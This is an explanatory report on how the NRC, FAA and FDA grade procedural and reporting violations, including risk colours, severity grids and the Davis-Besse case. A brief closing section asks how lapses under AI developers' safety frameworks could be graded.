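# How nuclear, aviation and drug regulators grade procedural violations, and how lapses under AI safety frameworks could be graded

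## Procedural violations and how regulators rank them

A procedural violation is a failure to do, record, report or get approval for something that a safety rule requires, whether or not anything became less safe as a result. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and drug factories often find violations that harmed nobody, and they have to decide how much each one matters. In the United States, regulators in all three fields use written schemes to rank a violation, or sometimes a whole inspection, on a short scale. The rank helps determine the response, which can range from a conversation to the loss of a licence.

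Suppose a rule requires a mechanic to inspect an aircraft part every 100 flight hours. The mechanic misses an inspection, and the aircraft keeps flying for some weeks before somebody notices, inspects the part and finds it sound. The operator broke the inspection rule but not the rule that an aircraft must be fit to fly, since the part was sound the whole time. How serious was the breach?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, addresses almost exactly this case. In its *Compliance and Enforcement Program* order, the FAA (2022) tells its lawyers to grade a violation on the facts of the case but to ignore "fortuitous" ones. A missed inspection may be more hazardous the longer it is overdue, but "it is not less hazardous because no problems were detected" when the inspection was eventually carried out. Likewise, breaking an operating rule in heavy traffic is no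 less hazardous because no collision followed.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear plants, gives its inspectors nearly the opposite advice. In one case from the NRC's *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023), operators skipped a page of the procedure for testing a safety-related pump, leaving one section of the test unrecorded. The violation is minor if the pump then passes the complete test, or if the last full test and the recorded part of this one show that the pump worked. It is more than minor if the later test shows that the pump would have failed to perform a safety function.

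So an NRC inspector can settle the matter using the later result, which the FAA's lawyers must disregard. The two agencies give this advice at different stages, which makes the conflict a little less sharp. The NRC's inspectors are deciding whether an issue belongs in an inspection report, while the FAA's lawyers are choosing a penalty after the agency has decided on legal action. The FAA settles many lapses with training or counselling before a lawyer is involved. Their reasoning still differs. The NRC treats the later test as evidence of the condition the pump was in all along, and if the pump was fine, there was little danger. The FAA looks at what the operator knew at the time. The operator flew without knowing whether the part was sound, and an operator who does that often enough will eventually fly with a bad part.

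### Procedural and substantive violations

A substantive violation, unlike a procedural one, breaches the safety condition itself, as when a worker receives more than the permitted radiation dose, an airline flies an unairworthy aircraft, or a company ships a contaminated drug. In the NRC's examples, this distinction does not determine how serious a violation is. In one example, a worker setting a metal insert into a safety-related concrete wall fails to use the level that the procedure requires, and the insert ends up tilted by 6 degrees where the specification allows 3. Skipping the level is a procedural violation and the tilt is a substantive one, but the NRC treats both as minor if the plant can show that the insert is acceptable as it stands.

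Some requirements are hard to place on either side. In another of the NRC's examples, a plant tests a charging pump every 18 months. The pump's vibration reached 0.324 inches per second, which was within the acceptable limit of 0.325 but above the plant's own administrative limit of 0.320. Exceeding the administrative limit meant the plant had to test the pump every nine months instead, but nobody noticed and the schedule stayed the same. The plant had therefore lost an early warning, though the pump was still acceptable. The NRC calls the lapse minor if somebody catches it before the nine months are up.

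Paperwork lapses are hardest to separate from safety problems where a record is the only evidence that something is safe. A standby pump normally sits idle until an emergency, so the main evidence that it will work is that it passed its last test. If the record of that test is missing, an inspector cannot tell whether the pump passed or was never tested. The NRC gives the example of ten air handling units. Workers said all ten had been tested, but two had no record of the air flow test. Control room instruments showed that those two had about the same air flow as the others, which is enough to make the lapse minor. If a significant number of records were missing, enough to put the units' operation in doubt, the lapse would be more than minor even if every unit worked.

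Regulators also have a more general reason not to dismiss procedural violations. In a notice revising its enforcement policy, the NRC (2026) states that compliance with its regulations "presumptively" assures adequate protection of the public. The agency presumes that a plant is safe because it follows the rules, rather than measuring its safety directly, so each violation weakens the basis for that presumption, even if it causes no harm.

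### Violation, grade, sanction and accident rating

Four separate matters are often confused in discussions of these schemes: whether anyone broke a rule, how serious the breach was, what the regulator does about it, and how bad any resulting accident was. The NRC's *Enforcement Policy* (2025) treats the first three as separate steps. Staff identify a violation, assess its significance, and then "disposition" it, the agency's word for choosing the response.

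A regulator can act on a problem without formally finding that anyone broke a rule. Drug inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list the problems they see on Form 483, but according to the FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* page, the form is not a final decision that any condition violated the rules. The company normally has 15 business days to respond. The FAA likewise does not count its milder responses, such as agreed retraining or a warning notice, as findings of violation, although its staff consider them if the same person errs again.

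A grade is the rank a regulator gives a violation or finding, and a sanction is the action it takes in response. The same grade can lead to different sanctions. For example, the FAA generally suspends the certificates of individual pilots and mechanics but fines airlines, because grounding an airline would disrupt service to the public. Some sanctions are not meant as punishment. The FAA revokes a certificate when it concludes that the holder is unqualified, and it regards revocation as a remedy for a danger, separate from any penalty for past conduct.

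Accidents are rated under a separate system. The best-known scale is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and an OECD agency introduced in 1990. The NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* page describes it as a tool for promptly telling governments, the media and the public how significant an event is for safety. The scale has seven levels and is logarithmic, so each level represents a multiple of the severity of the one below. The IAEA warns against using it to assess or compare the safety performance of facilities, organisations or countries. A rating doesn't directly measure how badly an operator behaved, because an operator can break a rule without causing an event, and events can also come from hazards that the rules don't cover.

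### The three regulators

The NRC licenses the civilian use of nuclear materials, from power reactors and fuel plants to the radioactive sources in medical and industrial equipment. It published its first enforcement policy in 1980. The latest revision took effect on 27 February 2026, and the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) records that the agency updated its staff manual to match in July. The NRC ranks violations by severity level, from I (the worst) to IV, and calls those below level IV "minor". For most violations at power reactors, it instead uses colours, from green (the least serious) to red.

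The FAA issues the certificates that pilots, mechanics, airlines, repair stations and aircraft manufacturers need to work, and it also oversees commercial space launches. It grades violations at three severity levels, with level 3 the most severe, whereas on the NRC's scale lower numbers are more severe. A table in the FAA's 2018 enforcement order assigns a level to each common type of violation, based on what the agency calls its experience and expertise. The FAA (2018) lists the order as still active, with thirteen sets of changes. The thirteenth, in January 2026, created a special enforcement programme for drones, according to the agricultural pilots' association (NAAA, *FAA Implements Special Emphasis Enforcement Program for UAS Operations*, 2026).

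The FDA inspects factories in the US and abroad that make drugs for the US market. It checks whether they follow current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the rules for how companies must make, test and document their products. The FDA grades each factory inspection as a whole, while the NRC and the FAA mostly grade individual breaches. "No action indicated" means that the factory is in an acceptable state. "Voluntary action indicated" means that inspectors found objectionable conditions that the company can correct by itself, and "official action indicated" means that the factory's state is unacceptable. By the FDA's count, more than 90% of inspections end with an acceptable result. If a factory is graded unacceptable, the agency may withhold approval of any pending drug application that names it, which can cost a company far more than a fine.

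### Why regulators grade at all

Regulators rank violations partly because they have many rules and few inspectors. The NRC accepts that some of its requirements matter more to safety than others and tries to direct its resources accordingly, so its inspectors do not normally write up minor violations. The FDA ranks factories by risk to decide which to inspect each year.

Grading violations by safety significance is also fairer. A review team that the NRC set up in 1994 to examine its enforcement programme approved of this practice and of matching violations with graduated sanctions, from a written notice to an order. NRC Commissioner Crowell (2025), in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*, wrote that both the agency and the companies it regulates benefit when severity closely follows the risk of the underlying issue.

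Grading also helps regulators learn about lapses. Most lapses happen where no inspector is present, and the people who know about them work for the company. If every admitted mistake brought a heavy penalty, they would have good reason to keep quiet. The FAA runs several voluntary reporting programmes to encourage them to come forward. In *Order 8000.373C* (2022), which sets out its general approach to compliance, the agency reasons that it can best correct simple mistakes and flawed procedures by finding the root cause and improving training. It treats reckless and intentional violations separately, as more serious. A scheme without grades could offer leniency to people who admit honest mistakes only by offering it to everyone.

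The main worry about grading is that firms will treat a rule as optional if breaking it earns only a low grade. Under the NRC's approach, a minor violation brings no enforcement action and usually no mention in an inspection report. A manager who skips a test when it is due, runs it late and gets a good result has saved some time and faced no penalty, and may well conclude that the test was unnecessary. Each good result strengthens that conclusion, until a bad one occurs. The agencies have tried to prevent this. The NRC requires licensees to correct even minor violations, and a violation stops being minor if the licensee wilfully lets it continue by refusing to correct it within a reasonable time. The FAA insists on a return to compliance in every case, however mild its response. These safeguards address firms that leave known lapses uncorrected, but they do less about a firm that corrects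 every lapse promptly and then commits a slightly different one, particularly if nobody records the small ones.

### The same question for AI developers

In an AI safety framework, a developer of advanced AI models states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what safeguards it will apply once a model reaches a given level of ability, known as a capability threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published one. A developer can fall short of its framework in much the same way that an airline misses an inspection. For example, it might release a model before finishing a promised test, then run the test and find the model safely below the threshold. The NRC's examples also cover plants that depart from a "self-imposed standard", so the comparison can still apply when the developer wrote the rule itself.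 But there is not yet the long experience with AI that the FAA had with aviation when it filled in its table. How to grade lapses is now also a legal question, because a California law ties the penalty for certain lapses to their "severity" without defining the word.

### Five ideas about what makes a breach serious

The nuclear, aviation and drug schemes draw on five main criteria, and the missed aircraft inspection would be graded differently under each. The first is the harm the breach caused or credibly could have caused. If the part was sound, the grade depends on what other safeguards stood between a defect and a crash. The second is how far the breach kept the regulator from seeing problems or making decisions, so the case is much worse if the maintenance log shows the inspection as done. The third is lost assurance. A single gap in good records is minor under this criterion, but a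 maintenance department that cannot show which inspections it carried out has a serious violation even if every part is sound. The fourth is fault, which separates a mechanic who forgot the inspection from a manager who decided that the aircraft was too busy to stop. The fifth is whether the operator found the gap itself, admitted it, and kept it from happening again. Regulators mostly consider this later conduct when they choose the sanction.

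## Ranking by harm: nuclear severity levels and risk colours

The NRC grades most violations by the harm they caused or could have caused, using two systems. The older one, traditional enforcement, assigns severity levels. The Reactor Oversight Process, which the agency introduced in 2000, assigns colours based on how much a problem at a power reactor added to the risk of an accident. Traditional enforcement still covers licensees without power reactors. It also covers violations at power reactors that did actual harm, interfered with the agency's oversight or were wilful, because the colour system is poorly suited to them.

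### Severity levels

As NRC chairman, Wright approved the text of the revised enforcement policy, with edits (*Notation Vote Response Sheet*). That text bases a violation's severity level mainly on how bad its consequences were or could have been. The condition of a safety system illustrates the top three levels.

| Grade | Actual or possible consequences | Safety system |
|---|---|---|
| Level I | Serious | Failed when an event called on it |
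| Level II | Significant | Incapable of doing its job for an extended period |
| Level III | Moderate | Incapable of doing its job for a relatively short period |
| Level IV | None, or very little potential for any, but still of more than minor concern | |
| Minor | Less significant than level IV | |

Severity levels can also depend on factors other than harm. Wilful violations typically start at level III, and a violation that interfered with a regulatory decision can be graded level III or IV even if it endangered no one.

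The policy's examples for reactors follow a similar pattern. A violation is level I if a system designed for serious accidents fails when it is needed in one, and level II if the system would have failed but was never needed. It is level III if the system might well have worked but was not fully qualified, meaning the plant lacked the required proof that the equipment could withstand accident conditions such as heat and steam. The NRC does not regard its examples as exhaustive or controlling, so staff can depart from them.

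Chance alone can separate level I from level II. If two plants neglected the same valve for the same number of months and only one had an accident in that time, that plant would get level I and the other level II, a difference of only one level. Plants have more control over duration, which separates levels II and III in the general definitions, because frequent testing finds faults sooner.

### Colours and added risk

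The colour system starts with a "performance deficiency". The NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026) defines this as a plant's failure to meet a requirement or one of its own standards, when the plant could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. If the deficiency is more than minor, it becomes a "finding" and gets a colour.

The NRC grades a procedural lapse by the added risk from the physical problem it led to. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the manual chapter that governs the colours, gives the example of a pump that does not work. The broken pump is a "degraded condition", and the deficiency that the NRC grades is the failure to write an adequate maintenance procedure for it.

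Analysts measure the added risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident at a particular plant. Its main output is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's fuel. A second output, the large early release frequency, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can protect themselves. Analysts run the model with and without the degraded condition, and the difference determines the colour. The latest version of the thresholds took effect on 18 May 2026 and uses the historical values of one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 per year.

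| Colour | Significance | Added core damage frequency, per year | Added large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 1 in 10,000,000 |
| White | Low | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 | Above that, up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above that, up to 1 in 10,000 | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 |

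Suppose a plant skips a monthly test that would have shown a safety pump to be broken. The next test reveals the fault 30 days later, and the plant fixes it at once. Suppose also that, while the pump is out of service, the core damage frequency is higher by 6 in 100,000 per year. The pump was out for only part of the year, so the added risk is:

6 × 10⁻⁵ × (30 ÷ 365) ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁶

That is 4.9 in a million, which makes the finding white. The finding would have been green if the fault had lasted six days or less, and yellow if it had lasted 61 days. A full year would add 60 in a million, which is still yellow. The NRC counts repair time towards the total if the pump could not function during the repair, so a slow repair can also move the finding to a more serious colour.

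The number does not always determine the colour, because NRC staff also consider qualitative information. The agency calls this approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". An inspector makes the initial assessment, and a panel reviews any finding that might be white or worse. If the panel provisionally rates the finding above green, the plant can respond in writing or at a public conference, and it can appeal against the final decision. The agency aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

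### Grading harm that did not happen

The top three severity levels all include violations that harmed nobody. A violation can reach level I by creating a substantial potential for serious consequences, level II by creating the potential for substantial consequences, and level III by creating a potential for moderate ones. These phrases are hard to tell apart on their own. Staff look for a credible scenario in which the violation could have led to significant harm, and whether one exists depends largely on how many barriers were left.

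Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary of the current guidance, gives a rule for isolation valves in pipes through the containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident. If one valve does not work but another in the same line does, and the isolation pathway is otherwise sound, the finding is green. The rule would not apply if both valves had failed, even if no accident had occurred and nothing had leaked.

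The NRC applied similar reasoning in a letter about a plant that lost its shutdown cooling, the system that removes heat from the fuel after the reactor stops. Operators restored cooling well before the water could boil, and the agency acknowledged no actual safety consequence. It still gave the finding a preliminary grade above green. The loss came early in the outage, when no automatic system was available to inject water and the containment was not functional, so preventing an accident depended mostly on the operators' response.

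For radiation doses, the NRC has gone further in discounting luck. Under traditional enforcement, if a worker's dose stayed below the legal limit only by luck, the agency grades the violation as if the dose had exceeded the limit. For example, a worker might enter a room without the required radiation survey and leave early only because of a phone call, when a few more minutes inside would have put the worker over the limit. The recorded dose would be legal, but not because of the plant's controls. Under this "fortuitous" rule, the grade depends mainly on whether the plant had adequate controls, and much less on the size of the dose.

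The colour system once had a similar test for workers' doses, but the NRC weakened it in August 2026. Previously, a near miss with a "substantial potential for overexposure" could lead to a finding above green. According to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026), such potential now only indicates that a deficiency is more than minor.

These rules have little effect on a plant that skipped a test of a pump that turns out to work. The pump could have done its job all along, so the skipped test created no credible accident scenario. The fortuitous rule would fit poorly even if it covered pumps, because it deals with cases in which something unplanned prevented likely harm, whereas most untested pumps work. For the colour system, the NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026) instructs inspectors to describe the degraded condition "without any hypothetical situations,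 failures, or occurrences", so they cannot grade the lapse on the basis that the pump might have been broken.

A regulator could grade the skipped test on what the plant knew at the time, which is closer to the FAA's approach to a missed inspection. Suppose that one pump in a hundred has failed by the time its monthly test is due. Skipping the test then carries a 1% chance of leaving a broken pump in place for another 30 days. With the figures from the earlier example, the expected added risk is 1% of 4.9 in a million, or about 5 in 100 million, which is roughly a twentieth of the amount needed for a white finding. A single skipped test therefore gets a very low grade under either approach.

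They differ when a plant skips many tests. On those figures, 21 skipped tests would together carry enough expected risk for a white finding, even if every pump later proved sound. The NRC's method would not add up the risks, because inspectors screen each example of a problem separately. They can treat several degraded conditions with the same cause as one deficiency, but if all the pumps work, there are no degraded conditions to combine.

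### When a lapse is more than minor

Most paperwork lapses never receive a colour, because inspectors first decide whether the deficiency is more than minor. Until May 2026, they asked general questions, and a yes to any of them made the lapse more than minor. Could the lapse reasonably be seen as a precursor to a significant event? Could it lead to a more significant safety concern if left uncorrected? Did it harm the objective of one of the seven "cornerstones", the areas of safety into which the NRC divides its oversight? One cornerstone concerns whether the systems that respond to accidents are available, reliable and capable.

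The second question mattered most for procedural violations, because it let inspectors consider what a bad practice might eventually cause. A plant that kept poor test records could receive a finding even if its equipment was in good order, on the ground that the same habit would sooner or later hide a real fault. But almost any lapse could lead to something worse if it went on long enough, so the judgement depended heavily on what consequences the inspector could imagine.

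The NRC has abolished these questions. It moved the decision into the colour system's own guidance to reduce the judgement involved, according to its *Issue Screening* (2026). In September 2026 it also deleted its *Examples of Minor Issues* (NRC, 2026), including the skipped page in the pump test and the ten air handling units, because inspectors no longer use examples for this decision.

The new criteria are more specific and mostly concern the state of the equipment. Morgan Lewis reports that a deficiency is minor if the safety system stayed operable and could still perform its function in the risk model without repairs, compensatory measures, revised procedures or a new analysis. If the system needed any of these to be adequate, the finding is green. Degraded protection against floods, earthquakes or severe weather is also green if it lasted more than 24 hours but less than 14 days.

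Skipping the full pump test is still a minor lapse if the pump passes when the test is done. Under the old examples, a significant number of missing air flow records could be more than minor even if every air handling unit worked. Under the new criteria for safety systems, working units would point to a minor lapse, unless the plant had to do a new analysis to show that they were adequate. The new approach still gives some weight to lost evidence, since a plant that must reconstruct the proof of safety can end up with a green finding, but it gives less weight to the habit that led to the loss.

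Inspectors can also drop an issue before establishing whether the plant broke a rule if the requirement is ambiguous, settling the question would take considerable effort, and any violation could be no worse than green or level IV. In these cases the NRC estimates the grade first and uses that estimate to decide whether to look for a violation.

### The case for risk, and its limits

The strongest practical argument for grading by risk is that it puts very different problems on one scale. Analysts can estimate how much a blocked fire door and a badly maintained pump each add to the chance of core damage. Intuition is a poor guide to these risks, because a pump's importance depends on how many other systems at that plant could do the same job. The colours were meant to be more objective than the NRC's previous assessment system. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight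 Process Baseline Inspection Program*, recalls that critics saw the earlier system as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency.

Under this approach, the colour reflects the plant as well as the lapse. Findings above green were about 70% less frequent per year from 2015 onwards than from 2000 to 2014. King attributes much of the fall to plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous, and some of it to revised thresholds for security findings. The same careless maintenance can therefore receive a lower colour at a plant that has installed an extra backup. That is reasonable if the purpose is to direct inspectors towards danger, but it makes the colour a poorer measure of how carefully the plant follows its procedures.

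The more serious objection is that nobody can calculate the risk of many procedural lapses. A false log entry, a late report to the regulator and a radiation lapse that affects only workers all leave the core damage frequency unchanged. In early 2026, for example, inspectors found that Palisades, a Michigan plant preparing to restart, had failed to assess the internal radiation dose of several people who had been in areas with elevated airborne radioactivity (Ziolkowski 2026, *Palisades Nuclear Plant*). The reactor had no fuel when the inspection ended, so there was no core to damage. The NRC graded the finding green.

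That grade could not have come from core damage frequency, because the NRC uses separate criteria for worker safety. Those criteria also changed in August 2026, when the NRC removed two thresholds that could take a finding above green: a "compromised ability to assess dose" and a substantial potential for overexposure. The inspection came before the change and the report after it, so the dates alone do not show whether the change affected the grade.

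The NRC has several answers to the objection. Where it can, it attaches a number to the procedure itself. Before maintenance, for instance, a plant must assess how much risk it will face with equipment out of service. The NRC (2026) has a specific method for grading failures in these assessments. Among other things, inspectors ask whether a correct assessment would have put the work in a higher risk category or required extra precautions. If the answer to such questions is no, the lapse can be minor, and numerical thresholds separate minor lapses from green findings.

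When the available risk tools cannot give a good estimate, the NRC can use a qualitative method, described in its *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019). The agency considers how far the problem weakened safety margins and defence in depth, the practice of relying on several independent barriers rather than one. The NRC still assigns a colour, but its choice depends more on judgement, which the colour system was meant to reduce.

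The NRC also keeps traditional enforcement as a second track alongside the colour assessment. If a reactor violation interfered with the regulatory process, inspectors compare it with the examples in the enforcement policy and give it a severity level. Under the 2026 NRC directions, the violation normally gets only a severity level if the associated safety problem would be minor or green. If the safety problem might be worse, senior staff decide whether to pursue one track or both. The colour assessment can then inform the severity level, but the severity level is not supposed to influence the colour.

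This arrangement accepts the objection, since the NRC does not try to convert a false record into a fraction of a core damage accident. As a result, the two tracks have no common unit, and nobody can say whether a level III violation is worse than a yellow finding. The second track also covers only lapses that affect the regulator. A plant that is careless about its internal records but does not mislead the NRC may receive no grade from either track if its equipment works.

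### The 2026 revisions

The enforcement policy that took effect in February 2026 kept the basic structure of severity levels. Most of the changes, on which the NRC had sought public comments in December 2020, concern particular types of licensee. The agency revised the examples for fuel facilities, materials users, reactor operators and importers, and added a section on separate stores for spent fuel. It also moved its guidance on lost radioactive sources into a separate section, which Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) says will encourage licensees to respond promptly when material goes missing.

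The NRC removed its verbal descriptions of the colours from the policy, and staff then updated the definitions of white and yellow elsewhere. The numerical boundaries for yellow and red are the same as in the manual that the NRC (2011) issued fifteen years earlier, but the wording is milder. Yellow used to mean "substantial" significance and now means "moderate". A red finding used to indicate a decline in performance that "is" associated with an unacceptable loss of safety margin, and now indicates a decline that "may be" associated with such a loss.

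The changes to the Reactor Oversight Process were larger. They followed a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order that pressed the NRC to make its oversight more efficient. Besides the new test for minor deficiencies, King proposed changes that, together with earlier ones, would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. The justification was the industry's improved record. Over 25 years, the annual number of events that the NRC classes as precursors to a possible accident had fallen by about 60%, and since 2020 emergency reactor shutdowns had occurred at roughly half the rate of the programme's first five years. An NRC staff member formally dissented from the new screening test, but the agency did not publish the dissent. Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded the commissioners' approval on 25 March.

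The NRC expects fewer green findings, those of very low safety significance, as a result. The change affects what the agency records, but plants must still correct every violation. The number of green findings will therefore be a less reliable sign of whether plants are following their procedures more closely. King already regarded green findings as a weaker guide to performance than precursors, shutdowns and findings above green, because their number had depended partly on how inspectors applied the old test. But the more reliable measures mostly detect problems after equipment has failed or a reactor has shut down. The commissioners have asked for a review of the combined effect of these and other regulatory changes, and said that the agency could adjust its inspections again if safety performance declined significantly.

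## Ranking by damage to oversight: false, late and missing information

The NRC grades a false log entry by how much it interfered with oversight, because the entry doesn't add to the calculated risk of an accident. The agency calls such lapses regulatory process violations.

The NRC treats them separately because it relies on companies to tell it what happens inside their plants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this reliance in its 2004 report *Nuclear Regulation*. It found that operators typically write several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention. Because NRC inspectors concentrate on what matters most to safety, some of a plant's systems and activities get little oversight. The enforcement policy that Wright approved treats even accidental reporting failures as important, because compliance checks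 depend mainly on complete, accurate and timely records. That dependence is likely to grow, since the 2026 changes to reactor oversight are set to cut direct inspection hours.

Commissioner Crowell wanted severity to follow risk closely, but still supported keeping traditional enforcement alongside the colour ratings for violations that impair oversight. GAO acknowledged that companies must give the NRC complete and accurate information, but warned the agency not to rely too heavily on that requirement.

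### What counts as damage to oversight

The category covers false or incomplete information, missed reports, and changes a company made without the required notice, approval or analysis. It also covers failing to keep the final safety analysis report up to date. This report describes the plant and explains why it is safe. Engineers use it to judge later changes, so an error in it can lead to more errors.

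A plant can commit one of these violations without sending the NRC anything, because the accuracy rule also applies to records that the plant must keep on site. Losing a required record can also be a violation. The policy's examples put the loss at level III if the consequences were white or worse, and at level IV if it hampered an inspection or if a substantial number of similar records are missing. A plant missing many test records could therefore get level IV even if all the equipment works, although the colour system might treat the same lapse as minor.

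NRC staff can weigh several factors when they grade a regulatory process violation:

- the actual or potential consequences of the underlying problem
- whether the failure actually impeded or influenced the NRC's actions
- how senior the people involved were, and why they failed given their position and training
- whether the failure undermined the basis for the plant's licence.

The underlying problem may be trivial. The policy states that a violation of this kind does not automatically mean there is a safety concern.

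### Grading by what the regulator would have done

The policy grades its examples of false and missing information mostly on two factors, which together form a grid. The first is what the NRC would probably have done if it had received the right information. The second is whether the company was at fault, meaning that somebody acted deliberately or with careless disregard for the requirement.

| Probable response to the right information | Deliberate or careless disregard | Neither |
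|---|---|---|
| Order a halt, or other immediate action to protect the public | Level I | Level II |
| Reconsider a regulatory position, or open a substantial further inquiry | Level II | Level III |
| Widen the next scheduled inspection | No specific example, but wilful violations are typically at least level III | Level IV |

The policy illustrates the grid with a reactor under construction. The builder must write to the NRC to confirm that parts of the plant have passed their inspections and tests. A wrong letter that the NRC would have rejected if it had known the truth is a level III violation if the builder made an honest mistake, and level II if a company official lied or was careless about the facts. If the truth would have led the NRC to halt a significant portion of construction, the grades rise to level II and level I respectively.

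Fault therefore affects the grade as much as one step in the NRC's probable response. For example, an honest mistake that concealed grounds for a halt gets the same grade as a lie that concealed grounds for an inquiry.

Some examples have fixed grades, so staff do not have to work out what the NRC would have done. A deliberate failure to notify the agency of certain safety defects is level I. Plants also report performance indicators, which are colour-coded like inspection findings. An error in this data is level IV if accurate data would have changed an indicator from green to white, and level III if they would have changed it to yellow or red.

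### Late, missing and corrected information

The NRC may treat a late report as less serious than no report, depending on the circumstances. The grid suggests why. If a plant has 24 hours to report a fault that would lead the NRC to open an inquiry, but reports it two days late, the NRC can still open the inquiry, which might never have happened if the plant had stayed silent. But a short delay can do as much damage as silence if the NRC makes a decision in the meantime, such as approving a restart the day before it receives a report of a cracked pipe.

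The policy's examples also take account of how urgent a report is. For companies that use radioactive materials, failing to make an immediate or 24-hour report is a level III violation, while failing to make a 15-day or 30-day written report is level IV.

The NRC does not normally cite a company for failing to report a condition unless the company actually knew about it. It will normally cite a company that knew the facts but did not realise it had to report them. Excusing companies that did not know about a condition could give them a reason not to look for problems. Separate rules reduce that incentive by requiring plants to investigate significant problems, and breaking those rules is itself a violation.

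The NRC generally takes no enforcement action if a company promptly finds and corrects an error before the NRC relies on the information or questions it. If the NRC has already relied on the information, it normally takes some action even after a correction. A company that discovers an honest error and leaves it uncorrected may face a more severe response than it would have for the original mistake. The NRC does not normally cite a company for a statement that was accurate at the time but that later discoveries proved wrong, if the company corrects it once the new information is available.

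The NRC is more lenient about spoken statements because the speaker has less time to check them. It does not normally act on an inaccurate unsworn remark unless the speaker showed at least careless disregard or was a company official giving significant information. It may also act if the company received a transcript containing the error and did not correct it in time.

### Changes made without approval

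The NRC uses a different method for changes that a plant makes without permission. Under the regulation 10 CFR 50.59, a plant can change its equipment or procedures without asking the NRC if it first evaluates the change and finds that its licence does not need amending. Otherwise it must apply for an amendment. Because the plant does the evaluation itself, a poor one can prevent the NRC from reviewing a change that needed its approval.

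The policy grades these violations by the risk of the change itself. If the plant should have obtained an amendment, the violation is level III when the change is white, yellow or red, and level IV when it is green. For example, a plant might replace an automatic control with a manual procedure without seeking approval. If the change adds 5 in a million per year to the core damage frequency, it is white and the violation is level III, whereas an increase of 5 in 10 million per year is green and makes it level IV.

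This method is easier to apply than the grid because analysts can study the change itself instead of guessing what the NRC would have decided. But it does not measure how much control the agency lost. If a plant makes a safe change without asking the NRC, the violation is level IV even if the agency would have refused permission.

### What Davis-Besse told the NRC

The best-known test of the NRC's approach came at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. On 6 March 2002, the plant's operator told the NRC that it had found corrosion in the head of the reactor vessel, the steel lid over the reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack in one of the nozzles that carry the control rod mechanisms through the lid. According to the NRC, the damage covered more than 20 square inches. GAO called it the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident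 in 1979.

The operator, FirstEnergy, had known for years that boric acid was collecting on the lid. During a refuelling shutdown in April 2000, workers cleaned part of the lid and inspected only that part. However, the work log recorded that they had done the cleaning "without deviation". A second record stated that they had removed the accumulated deposits and found no damage. The plant restarted in May.

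In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC sent a bulletin asking operators about the condition of theirs. It asked the most susceptible plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy replied in September and October. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) identifies five inaccurate or incomplete passages in those replies:

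- FirstEnergy wrote that the narrow gap above the lid did not impede a proper visual inspection. Its own documents recorded that workers had limited ability to inspect the top of the lid.
- The NRC asked about anything that limited access to the bare metal. FirstEnergy did not mention that heavy deposits had blocked access in 1998 and 2000.
- It reported "some accumulation" of boric acid in 2000, but not the corrosion that was evident in its photographs and video.
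- It reported no visible evidence of leaking nozzles, although the deposits had prevented it from inspecting all of them.
- It wrote that workers had inspected and cleaned the lid in 1996. In fact, they had not inspected the area around every nozzle, and old deposits were still there in 1998.

By November, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency never issued it. Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, wrote in a reply to the agency's inspector general, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (2003), that FirstEnergy had initially planned to run the reactor until the end of March 2002. The company eventually agreed to stop by 16 February and to take extra precautions until then. Workers discovered the corrosion during that shutdown.

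### How the NRC graded the violations

In April 2005, the NRC cited FirstEnergy for nine violations and proposed fines for five of them.

| Violation | Grade | Proposed fine |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor with a coolant leak, May 2000 to February 2002 | Red | $5,000,000 |
| Wilfully false records of the 2000 cleaning and inspection | Level I | $110,000 |
| Wilfully false or incomplete answers to the NRC in 2001 | Level I | $120,000 |
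| Wilfully closing reports of boric acid without finding the cause | Level II | $110,000 |
| Wilfully failing to clean and inspect the whole lid | Level II | $110,000 |
| Failing to find the cause of other warning signs, such as clogged air coolers | Red | None |
| An inadequate procedure for controlling boric acid corrosion | Red | None |
| False statements in 1998 records, not wilful | Level III | None |
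| False statements in a 1993 record and a 2000 audit, not wilful | Level IV | None |

The NRC justified both level I grades by saying it would have taken a different position, "including the issuance of an Order", if it had known about the leak. If so, today's grid would lead to the same grade. The two level II violations show how a company that avoids learning the truth can still be cited under other rules. FirstEnergy closed three reports about the deposits without finding out where the acid came from, so it could not have reported the cause.

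The proposed fines came to $5.45 million, which the NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) described as the largest single fine the agency had ever proposed. The level I violations accounted for only $230,000, or about 4%. That share is a poor measure of how seriously the NRC took the false information, because the law capped fines at $110,000 or $120,000 per violation per day, and the agency fined each level I violation for a single day. The leak was a continuing violation that lasted 21 months, so the maximum fine for it was about $75 million.

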